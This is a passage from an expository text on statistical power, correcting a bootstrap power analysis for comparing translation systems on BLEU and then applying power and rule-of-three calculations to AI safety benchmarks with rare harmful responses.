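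A recalculation from the published numbers suggests a simpler cause. The value 0.099 is an effect size in standard deviations, but Zhu added it to raw BLEU scores. The real gap in raw BLEU is 0.014, so the shift was about seven times too large. It moved system B's median score from 0.227 to 0.326, which is higher than three-quarters of B's original scores. The algorithm also added the shift to the existing gap, so the simulated gap was 0.113.

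If d is the mean difference between the two systems on the same sentence divided by the standard deviation of those differences, that standard deviation is about 0.141 (0.014/0.099), and the simulated gap was 0.8 standard deviations. A one-sided paired t test on ten sentences has about 75% power to detect a gap that large, close to the 80% that Zhu read from the curve. The table separates the two mistakes, with all figures recalculated for a one-sided paired t test on independent sentences.

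| Shift added to B | Existing gap | Simulated gap | In standard deviations | Power with ten sentences | Sentences for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.099 (Zhu's curve) | Kept | 0.113 | 0.80 | 75% | 12 |
| 0.099 | Removed | 0.099 | 0.70 | 65% | 14 |
| 0.014 | Kept | 0.028 | 0.20 | 14% | 160 |
| 0.014 | Removed | 0.014 | 0.10 | 9% | 630 |

Most of the error comes from using the wrong unit, but keeping the existing gap would cause an error even with the right unit. It would double the simulated gap, making the required sample size appear to be a quarter of the correct one.

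These figures depend on which standard deviation Zhu used for d. The toolkit paper by Zhu and colleagues uses the standard deviation of the paired differences, as the table does, but the thesis uses the pooled standard deviation of the two systems' scores. If Zhu used the pooled one, the standard deviation of the differences also depends on the correlation between those scores. At a correlation of 0.5, the two standard deviations are equal and the figures stay the same. At 0.7, power at ten sentences would be 91% and the real gap would need about 380 sentences. At 0.3, power would be 63% and the gap would need about 880 sentences. The mistake explains a jump in power near ten sentences at all three correlations.

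Whether the WMT test set was too large depends on the gap a researcher wants to detect. The figure of 630 sentences does not answer this, because it assumes the gap observed on the same data. A test on 3,005 independent sentences has about 99% power to detect a true gap of 0.01, or one point on BLEU's 100-point scale, but only 62% power to detect half a point. Reaching 80% power for half a point would take about 4,950 sentences. Zhu's label of "negligible" does not help in choosing the gap to detect, because it is based on d and not on the raw gap.

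### Why the articles matter

The calculations so far treat the 3,005 sentences as independent. But sentences from the same article tend to resemble each other, so the test set may be closer to a sample of 113 articles than to one of 3,005 sentences.

Suppose the score differences of two sentences from the same article have a correlation of 0.05. With about 27 sentences per article, the standard error of the average difference is about 1.5 times as large as for independent sentences. A test set of 630 sentences, or about 24 articles, would have roughly 50% power, instead of 80%, to detect a gap of 0.014. A t test that ignored the articles would give a false positive about 14% of the time instead of 5%.

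A program that resamples single sentences cannot account for dependence between sentences from the same article. It draws each sentence separately, so the average of its artificial dataset varies as if all the sentences were independent, and the power curve is the one that independent sentences would give.

The usual solution is the block bootstrap, also called the cluster bootstrap, which draws whole groups with replacement. *Use of the bootstrap in analysing cost data from cluster randomised trials* describes two versions for medical trials that assign whole groups of patients to a treatment. One keeps every patient in the drawn groups, while the other also resamples the patients within each drawn group.

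Zhu used whole articles for the significance test but not for the power estimate. Articles in the test set have between 10 and 100 sentences, and Zhu feared that drawing them whole would quickly make the samples too large. The program therefore drew single sentences and treated those from the same article as a block. Zhu acknowledges that this approach is "innately flawed" because a real test set includes whole articles, and that measuring the power of the block bootstrap requires a different procedure.

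With ten sentences drawn from 113 articles, nearly every block contains a single sentence, so the block bootstrap hardly differs from an ordinary one. Zhu found that with larger samples, the block bootstrap tended to have less power than the other tests. It is probably too conservative for the artificial data, because it allows for dependence within articles, while drawing sentences individually removes the extra variation that this dependence causes.

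Zhu's concern about sample size is easy to address by plotting power against the number of articles. A sample of 24 articles contains about 640 sentences on average. The curve could not start at ten sentences, but no one would plan a translation test that small.

The thesis also gives some evidence of how strong the dependence was. Zhu resampled whole articles and got a one-sided 95% interval for A's score minus B's that ends at −0.010. Treating the sentences as independent, with a standard deviation of 0.141, gives the same endpoint. Because Zhu rounded the numbers, dependence within articles could still have widened the interval by up to about 15%, which would raise the 630 sentences to roughly 800. If the standard deviation was smaller than 0.141, the dependence could have been stronger.

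*What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models propose research ideas, shows a similar effect. Its 1,200 comparisons between proposals come from 200 research contexts, with six comparisons each. Because comparisons from the same context are dependent, resampling whole contexts instead of single comparisons widened the confidence intervals for four models by 11% to 27%. The benchmark would need 24% to 61% more contexts to return to the original width. The ranking of the models was the same in all 10,000 resamples.

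Software often accounts for dependence between items in some calculations but not others. The library *evalci* resamples whole clusters when it calculates confidence intervals, but the correlation setting in its power simulation does not model correlation between different items from the same passage. A user with clustered questions could therefore report a correct interval alongside a power estimate that is too high.

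### A corrected procedure

For two systems scored on the same articles, a bootstrap power estimate can avoid all three problems:

1. For each sentence, subtract system A's score from system B's.
2. Subtract the average of these differences from every one of them, so that the new average is zero.
3. Add δ, a gap in raw BLEU chosen from outside the sample.
4. Draw a chosen number of articles with replacement and keep all their sentences.
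5. Run the planned test, which should also allow for articles, and record whether it is significant.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 several thousand times. The share of significant results estimates the power.
7. Return to step 4 with a different number of articles to get a power curve.

Step 2 removes the observed gap, so δ is the only true difference left. Collings and Hamilton's method does this by drawing both samples from one group. Working with paired differences also keeps the advantage of scoring both systems on the same sentences, which would be lost if both samples were drawn separately from one system's scores.

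In step 3, the researcher has to justify an effect size. Researchers can estimate one from earlier WMT results if they have the earlier systems' translations and can recalculate the gaps on the same scale. Published gaps usually refer to BLEU calculated over a whole test set, and an average of sentence-level scores can give a different gap. Otherwise, researchers can choose the smallest gap that would matter to users.

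Setting δ to zero checks the procedure, as it does for Monte Carlo simulation. This is especially important if step 5 uses a bootstrap test on a small sample. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, found that bootstrap tests produced far too many false positives with small samples and advised against them below 50 observations. In their simulations with ten runs per algorithm and a true difference of half a standard deviation, the bootstrap test was significant 26% of the time and the t test 18%, but the bootstrap test's apparent extra power came from rejecting too easily. In translation, articles are the independent units, so 24 articles are a small sample even if they contain 640 sentences.

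Colas and colleagues also applied the corrected order of steps to real results. They trained two reinforcement-learning algorithms, SAC and TD3, 192 times each on a simulated running robot. They centred both sets of scores at zero and shifted one set by a chosen effect, then repeatedly drew samples from each, ran a test and counted the rejections. The samples were not paired, because each run used its own random seed.

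For planning, they used the effect observed in the 192 runs, 0.93 standard deviations in favour of SAC. This is a reasonable use of an observed effect, because the large experiment supplies the assumption for smaller future ones. They report that 10 to 15 runs per algorithm would give 80% power. That looks like too few runs. For a normal distribution, 15 runs would give about 69% power, and 80% would take about 20. Their own table for a slightly larger effect of 1.0 gives 56% power with 10 runs and 87% with 20.

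A constant shift does not suit every kind of score. If both systems give a sentence the same translation, the difference is exactly zero. In the WMT case, subtracting the observed gap and adding a δ of 0.015 would turn all these ties into tiny wins for B, of 0.001. With a δ of 0.013 they would become tiny wins for A. This would hardly affect a t test, but a sign test counts every win equally, so a small change in δ could make its estimated power jump. One solution is to leave the ties at zero and shift only the other differences, by slightly more than δ, so that the average is still δ. If answers are scored as right or wrong, a shift produces impossible scores, and the simulation based on discordant items is a better choice.

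Multiplying the scores is another way to create an effect that keeps zeros at zero. *Measuring the effectiveness of integrated vector management with targeted outdoor residual spraying*, the protocol for a dengue trial in Malaysia, resampled the infection rates of whole localities 5,000 times. Each time, it randomly assigned localities to treatment or control and multiplied the treatment group's rates by the expected effect.

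The planners resampled infection rates from 2017–2018 because they had chosen the localities for their high rates in 2015–2016, and such rates tend to fall back later. Researchers who choose a pair of models because one did unusually well on a benchmark face the same problem, and resampling new data is safer for them too.

### Resampling without a shift

If a program skips steps 2 and 3 and only resamples the data, tests each resample and counts the significant results, it gives approximately the observed power. Zhu and colleagues' toolkit paper mentions resampling but no shift in its description of the bootstrap, so a reader could easily program it this way.

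The resamples come from data with an observed gap, so their gaps scatter around that gap and not around an independently chosen δ. If the original test statistic is z, the statistic in a resample of the same size is approximately z plus standard normal noise. For a two-sided 5% test, the share of resamples with a significant difference in the same direction as the original is therefore about

Φ(|z| − 1.96)

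which is the main term of the formula for observed power. In the comparison of two models on 1,000 questions, z was 1.46 and observed power was 31%. Resampling those questions would give a significant result in about 31% of resamples.

Drawing larger resamples has the same problem, although it produces a curve that looks useful for planning. If a resample has k times as many questions as the original, its statistic scatters around z√k. To reach 80% power, z√k must be 2.80, so the comparison with a z of 1.46 would need about 3.7 times as many questions. Every comparison with a p-value of 0.14 gives the same multiple, whatever its subject or size. The curve shows how much data would be needed if the true gap equaled the observed one, which is a weak basis for planning when the observed gap is barely distinguishable from zero.

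The bootstrap can also show how uncertain observed power is. The blog Enthusiasm Curbed (2019) simulated a study with 51 people in each of two groups and a true difference of half a standard deviation, which gives a true power of 70%. It then resampled the simulated data many times and calculated observed power for each resample, instead of counting significant results. The values ranged from about 10% to 90%.

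The range is wide because observed power varies as much as the corresponding p-value. Boos and Stefanski (2011), in *P-Value Precision and Reproducibility*, found that p-values vary surprisingly widely between samples in typical situations.

The blog's author notes that the bootstrapped differences in means were still fairly good evidence against a difference of zero, which the range of powers alone would not show. The range is a reasonable warning against relying on observed power, but the interval for the difference is more useful.

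### Using the variance and the interval

A power calculation also needs the shape and variance of the scores, which the bootstrap can supply. For an average over thousands of sentences, the normal formula gives nearly the same power as the bootstrap. Resampling is more useful for a rank-based test, for articles of very different lengths, or for a measure such as corpus BLEU that is not an average of sentence scores. For corpus BLEU, a program would have to resample the counts of matching phrases. It would also need another way to create the gap between the systems, because subtracting a mean from sentence scores would not be enough.

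The quality of this information depends on the sample size. With 3,005 sentences, the standard deviation of 0.141 would be fairly precise. With a pilot of 20 sentences, the variance could come out between about half and 1.7 times the true value even if the differences were normally distributed, so the estimate of 630 sentences could fall anywhere from about 300 to 1,090. Sentence-level BLEU has a long right tail, so a small pilot may also miss the unusual sentences that contribute much of the variance. More resamples do not help, because they all come from the same 20 sentences.

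After an evaluation, the bootstrap can also give a confidence interval for the difference between two systems. *Please, Don't Forget the Difference and the Confidence Interval* (Bestgen, 2022) recommends this for comparing language-processing systems. The bootstrap repeatedly draws test items with replacement, keeps both systems' predictions for each item, and recalculates the difference. The spread of these differences gives the interval, and the method works with any measure of performance.

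In one of Bestgen's examples, BERT-SPC was almost 5 points more accurate than MemNet at classifying the opinions in laptop reviews. The difference was significant, but its confidence interval ran from 1.3 to about 8 points, so the improvement could be substantial or too small to justify a model with many more parameters. Bestgen suggested testing the systems on independent data. Calculating the interval doesn't require assuming an effect size, although someone still has to decide which gains matter.

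Bestgen's second example shows that the interval can be more stable than the result of a significance test. Bestgen removed parts of a system that estimates the strength of emotions in tweets and compared the versions by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. Bestgen ran the cross-validation 20 times with different random splits. For three of the six comparisons on joy, the difference was significant in 3 to 7 of the 20 repetitions, so a researcher who ran it only once could have found a significant difference or not. But in all 20 repetitions, the observed difference in correlation was at most 0.018 and the lower end of the interval was at most 0.007, so none gave good evidence of an important difference.

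A normal 95% interval that treats sentences as independent, with the same standard deviation of 0.141, puts B's lead between about 0.009 and 0.019 BLEU. Accounting for the grouping of sentences into articles would widen the interval slightly. A buyer who would switch systems only for a lead of 0.03 can therefore rule out a lead that large, and one who would switch for 0.005 has good evidence that B leads by more than that on news text.

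## Safety benchmarks with rare failures

A bootstrap power estimate relies on variation in the observed scores, but the scores on a safety benchmark may hardly vary. A typical suite sends a model several hundred harmful requests and counts how often it complies, and a well-trained model may comply with only two or three. Researchers estimating the power of such a suite therefore have to take the failure rates, as well as the difference between them, from outside the sample.

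*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, July 2026) did this for eight public test suites. Red-teaming means trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. The paper argues that benchmarks give good evidence about common failures and very little about rare ones. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company, and such companies have a commercial interest in how developers test their systems.

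### Power to detect a halved harm rate

The audit uses only the number of prompts in each suite, not any model's scores. Kaur assumes that an older model gives a harmful response to 1% of prompts and a newer one to 0.5%, because a 50% reduction is the improvement most commonly claimed in safety reports. For each suite size, Kaur simulates 8,000 comparisons, drawing both models' failure counts from binomial distributions and applying a one-sided test at the 5% level.

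The effect size is therefore fixed in advance, but the starting rate is also an assumption. Kaur cites no study for the 1% starting rate and acknowledges that published estimates are sparse, but repeated the analysis at 8%, a rate from a 2022 red-teaming study. The table gives the results for four suites. The last two columns are calculated with the normal approximation for a one-sided test, Φ(Δ/SE − 1.645).

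| Suite | Prompts | Expected failures, older and newer model | Simulated power, 1% to 0.5% | Formula, 1% to 0.5% | Formula, 8% to 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 2.5 and 1.25 | 14.9% | 16.0% | 60% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 4 and 2 | 18.7% | 20.5% | 77% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 5.2 and 2.6 | 22.6% | 23.9% | 86% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 21 and 10.5 | 59.3% | 59.2% | > 99% |

None of the eight suites reaches 80% power at the 1% rate, but half do at 8%. The formula slightly overestimates power for the small suites because counts of two or three failures are far from normally distributed. With 250 prompts, most significant results come from simulations in which the newer model never fails and the older one fails at least three times. Even if the newer model had a true failure rate of zero, the test would be significant only 46% of the time.

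To find the number of prompts for 80% power, researchers can use the standard formula for comparing two proportions, which Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018) give in *Statistical primer*, a guide for heart surgeons:

n = (z_α√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z_β√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of prompts per model, p₁ and p₂ are the two harm rates, and p̄ is their average. For 80% power, z_β is 0.84, and z_α is 1.645 for a one-sided test or 1.96 for a two-sided one. With harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, the formula gives 3,681 prompts for a one-sided test and 4,673 for a two-sided one. Kaur's figures, 3,679 and 4,670, come from a simpler version of the formula that replaces the first square root with the second.

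For rare failures, the one-sided formula for the number of prompts needed to detect a halving of the harm rate reduces to about 37 divided by the older model's rate. Researchers therefore need enough prompts for the older model to fail about 37 times and the newer one about 18 times. That takes 433 prompts when the older model's rate is 8%, but about 37,000 when it is 0.1%.

The one-sided test can detect only improvement, so it would never flag a new model that had become more harmful. A one-sided test for an increase in the failure rate would need about 1,820 prompts to detect a doubling from 1% to 2%.

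Two of the rows are also for benchmarks that a 1% harm rate doesn't describe. The 250 XSTest prompts are safe requests that test whether a model refuses too often, and the 2,100 SafetyBench questions are a Chinese subset of a multiple-choice test. Their rows show the power that a harm test with the same number of prompts would have.

### When both models answer the same prompts

Kaur's simulation draws the two models' failures independently, as if each model had answered its own set of prompts. Evaluators usually give both models the same prompts, so they can use a paired test, which needs fewer prompts if the models tend to fail on the same ones.

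If the failures are independent, 1.49% of prompts are discordant. If half of the newer model's failures fall on prompts where the older model also fails, the discordant share is 1.0% and the one-sided test needs about 2,470 prompts. If all of the newer model's failures do, the share is 0.5% and the test needs about 1,230. This is the most overlap possible at these failure rates, for which Kotawala's formula gives a maximum correlation of 0.71 between the two models' scores. Pairing can therefore reduce the number of prompts needed by at most two-thirds.

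The choice of paired test matters more than usual when discordant prompts are this scarce. Suppose the suite has 520 prompts and the older model also fails on every prompt that the newer model fails on. On average, only 2.6 prompts are discordant, all in the newer model's favour. Used one-sided, the standard McNemar test needs a 3–0 split for significance and the exact version needs 5–0, which gives them 48% and 12% power. Simulations in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* also found that the exact version had considerably less power than the standard one. *SafeStart* (2026), which measures how much a method for running language models more cheaply harms their safety, used the exact test on 889 harmful requests, but with prompts designed to suppress refusals. Such attacks usually make failures more common, which gives any version of the test more discordant prompts.

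Related prompts have the opposite effect, and benchmark builders often write many prompts from one template. To adjust for this, Kaur divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts are equivalent to about 270 independent ones. The audit's main power figures don't account for pairing or templates, so they could be too low or too high for a real comparison.

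### Observed power from a handful of failures

Suppose two models each answer 520 prompts, and one fails 6 times and the other 2. If we treat the observed failure rates as the true rates, the one-sided formula gives an observed power of 0.41. With 4 and 3 failures, it gives 0.10. Both results are ordinary when the true rates are 1% and 0.5%, and the design's power to detect that difference is 22.6% in Kaur's simulation, whichever result occurs.

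One borderline answer that a judge could have scored either way can change observed power here by about ten percentage points. With 7 failures against 2, observed power would be 0.51, and with 5 against 2 it would be 0.31.

*PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how well language models adapt to a user's state, had a similar result with fewer cases. One version of the system failed 6 of 72 safety checks and the plain model failed 1. Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small counts, gave a p-value of 0.116, which corresponds to an observed power of 35%. The normal approximation gives a p-value just under 0.05 and an observed power of 50%. The paper instead reported a 95% interval for the difference, from −0.6 to +15.7 points, and described the imbalance as a hypothesis for later work. Because the interval extends to 15.7 points, the data could not rule out a large increase in safety failures.

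Kaur recommends that developers report "observed power" with their results, but uses the term to mean the power to detect a minimum difference chosen beforehand, so the figure does not restate the p-value.

### When no prompt fails

If both models pass all 520 prompts, every resample of the results also contains no failures. No test finds a difference in these resamples, so the estimated power is zero, whatever difference the researchers care about. The corrected bootstrap, which centres the differences at zero and adds a chosen gap, instead estimates a power of one. Every difference equals the gap, so the variance is zero and every resample looks significant. Observed power cannot be calculated, because both the difference and its standard error are zero.

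When failures are rare, it is common for both models in a comparison to have none. With true harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, both models would have no failures on 520 prompts 46% of the time.

Paciorek, Stone and Wehner (2017) describe the same problem in *Quantifying statistical uncertainty in the attribution of human influence on severe weather*. They compared how often an extreme event occurred in climate simulations with and without human emissions, and sometimes the event never occurred in one set. The bootstrap then fails because the data in that set have no variability, and in their simulations it also performed poorly when events were merely rare. Methods that work backwards from a significance test could still give a one-sided limit.

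The simplest such limit applies to a single model. If its true harm rate is p, the chance of no failures on n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence. For 520 prompts it is 0.57%, or one harmful response in 174. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the limit is close to 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some were reporting operations with no complications. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug regulation and warns that it can overstate the frequency of an unobserved side effect. The rule gives an upper limit, which may be far above the true rate.

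The rule also helps when neither model has any failures. No prompt was discordant, so at most about 0.57% of all such prompts would be. The gap between the models' harm rates can't exceed the share of discordant prompts, so the data support equivalence within 0.6 percentage points. But they don't usefully limit the ratio of the two rates, and one model could still be ten times as harmful as the other.

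*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) repairs the bootstrap interval by adding one artificial success and one artificial failure to the data before resampling. For 520 clean results, this gives an upper limit of 3/522, again about 0.57%. Anglin's simulations covered at most 250 texts and rates between 50% and 95%, so they do not test the method on failures this rare. For power, simulating from chosen harm rates, as Kaur did, is better.

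### Bounding one model's harm rate

Kaur argues that a suite too small to detect a difference between two models can still be large enough to show that one model's harm rate is below a limit. To assess whether a suite can show this, the audit uses the risk of false certification, the chance that a model with a given harm rate gets a clean result. At a harm rate of 1%, the risk is 0.5% on AdvBench, and 299 prompts are enough to keep it below 5%. Seven of the eight suites are at least that large. At a rate of 0.1%, the risk on AdvBench is 59.4%, and keeping it below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, more than any of the suites has.

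Bounding a failure rate is harder than the contrast between 299 and 3,679 prompts suggests. Testing 299 prompts limits the risk of passing a model that is too harmful, but it does not ensure that a safer model passes. A model with a true rate of 0.5% would fail at least once on 299 prompts, and so not pass, 78% of the time. For an 80% chance of showing that this model's rate is below 1%, researchers would need about 1,950 prompts and a rule that allows up to 12 failures. This is still only about half of the 3,679 needed to compare two models, because only one model's score is uncertain.

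Kaur measures the value of a clean result by how much it should change a reader's belief. Suppose a reader thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. A clean result on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, so the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 7%. If the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers the probability only from 50% to 44%. When the lower candidate rate is half the higher one, and the higher one is below about 0.13%, one harmful response among the 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a clean result.

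These calculations also depend on whether researchers count prompts or responses. In 2023, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Kaur calculated a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card does not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so a reader cannot work out how often a user would receive a harmful response. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact counts of both failures and trials.

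A clean result also bounds the harm rate only for prompts like those in the suite. Kaur compared the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts with 9,089 real requests to chatbots, and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the real requests. The real requests came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how much the benchmarks differ from real attacks. If attackers use methods that the suite does not include, its upper limit of 0.57% does not apply to those attacks.

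For very rare harms, Kaur suggests finding tests that separate safe from unsafe models more sharply, since larger suites soon become impractical. In a hypothetical example, a red-teaming campaign elicits harm from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One campaign that elicits no harm then provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. Estimating the 90% requires running the same campaign on a model known to have the dangerous capability, and estimating the 10% requires running it on models known to be acceptable, which is harder to arrange. An attack success rate of 90% would provide no evidence if the campaign succeeded equally often against acceptable models.
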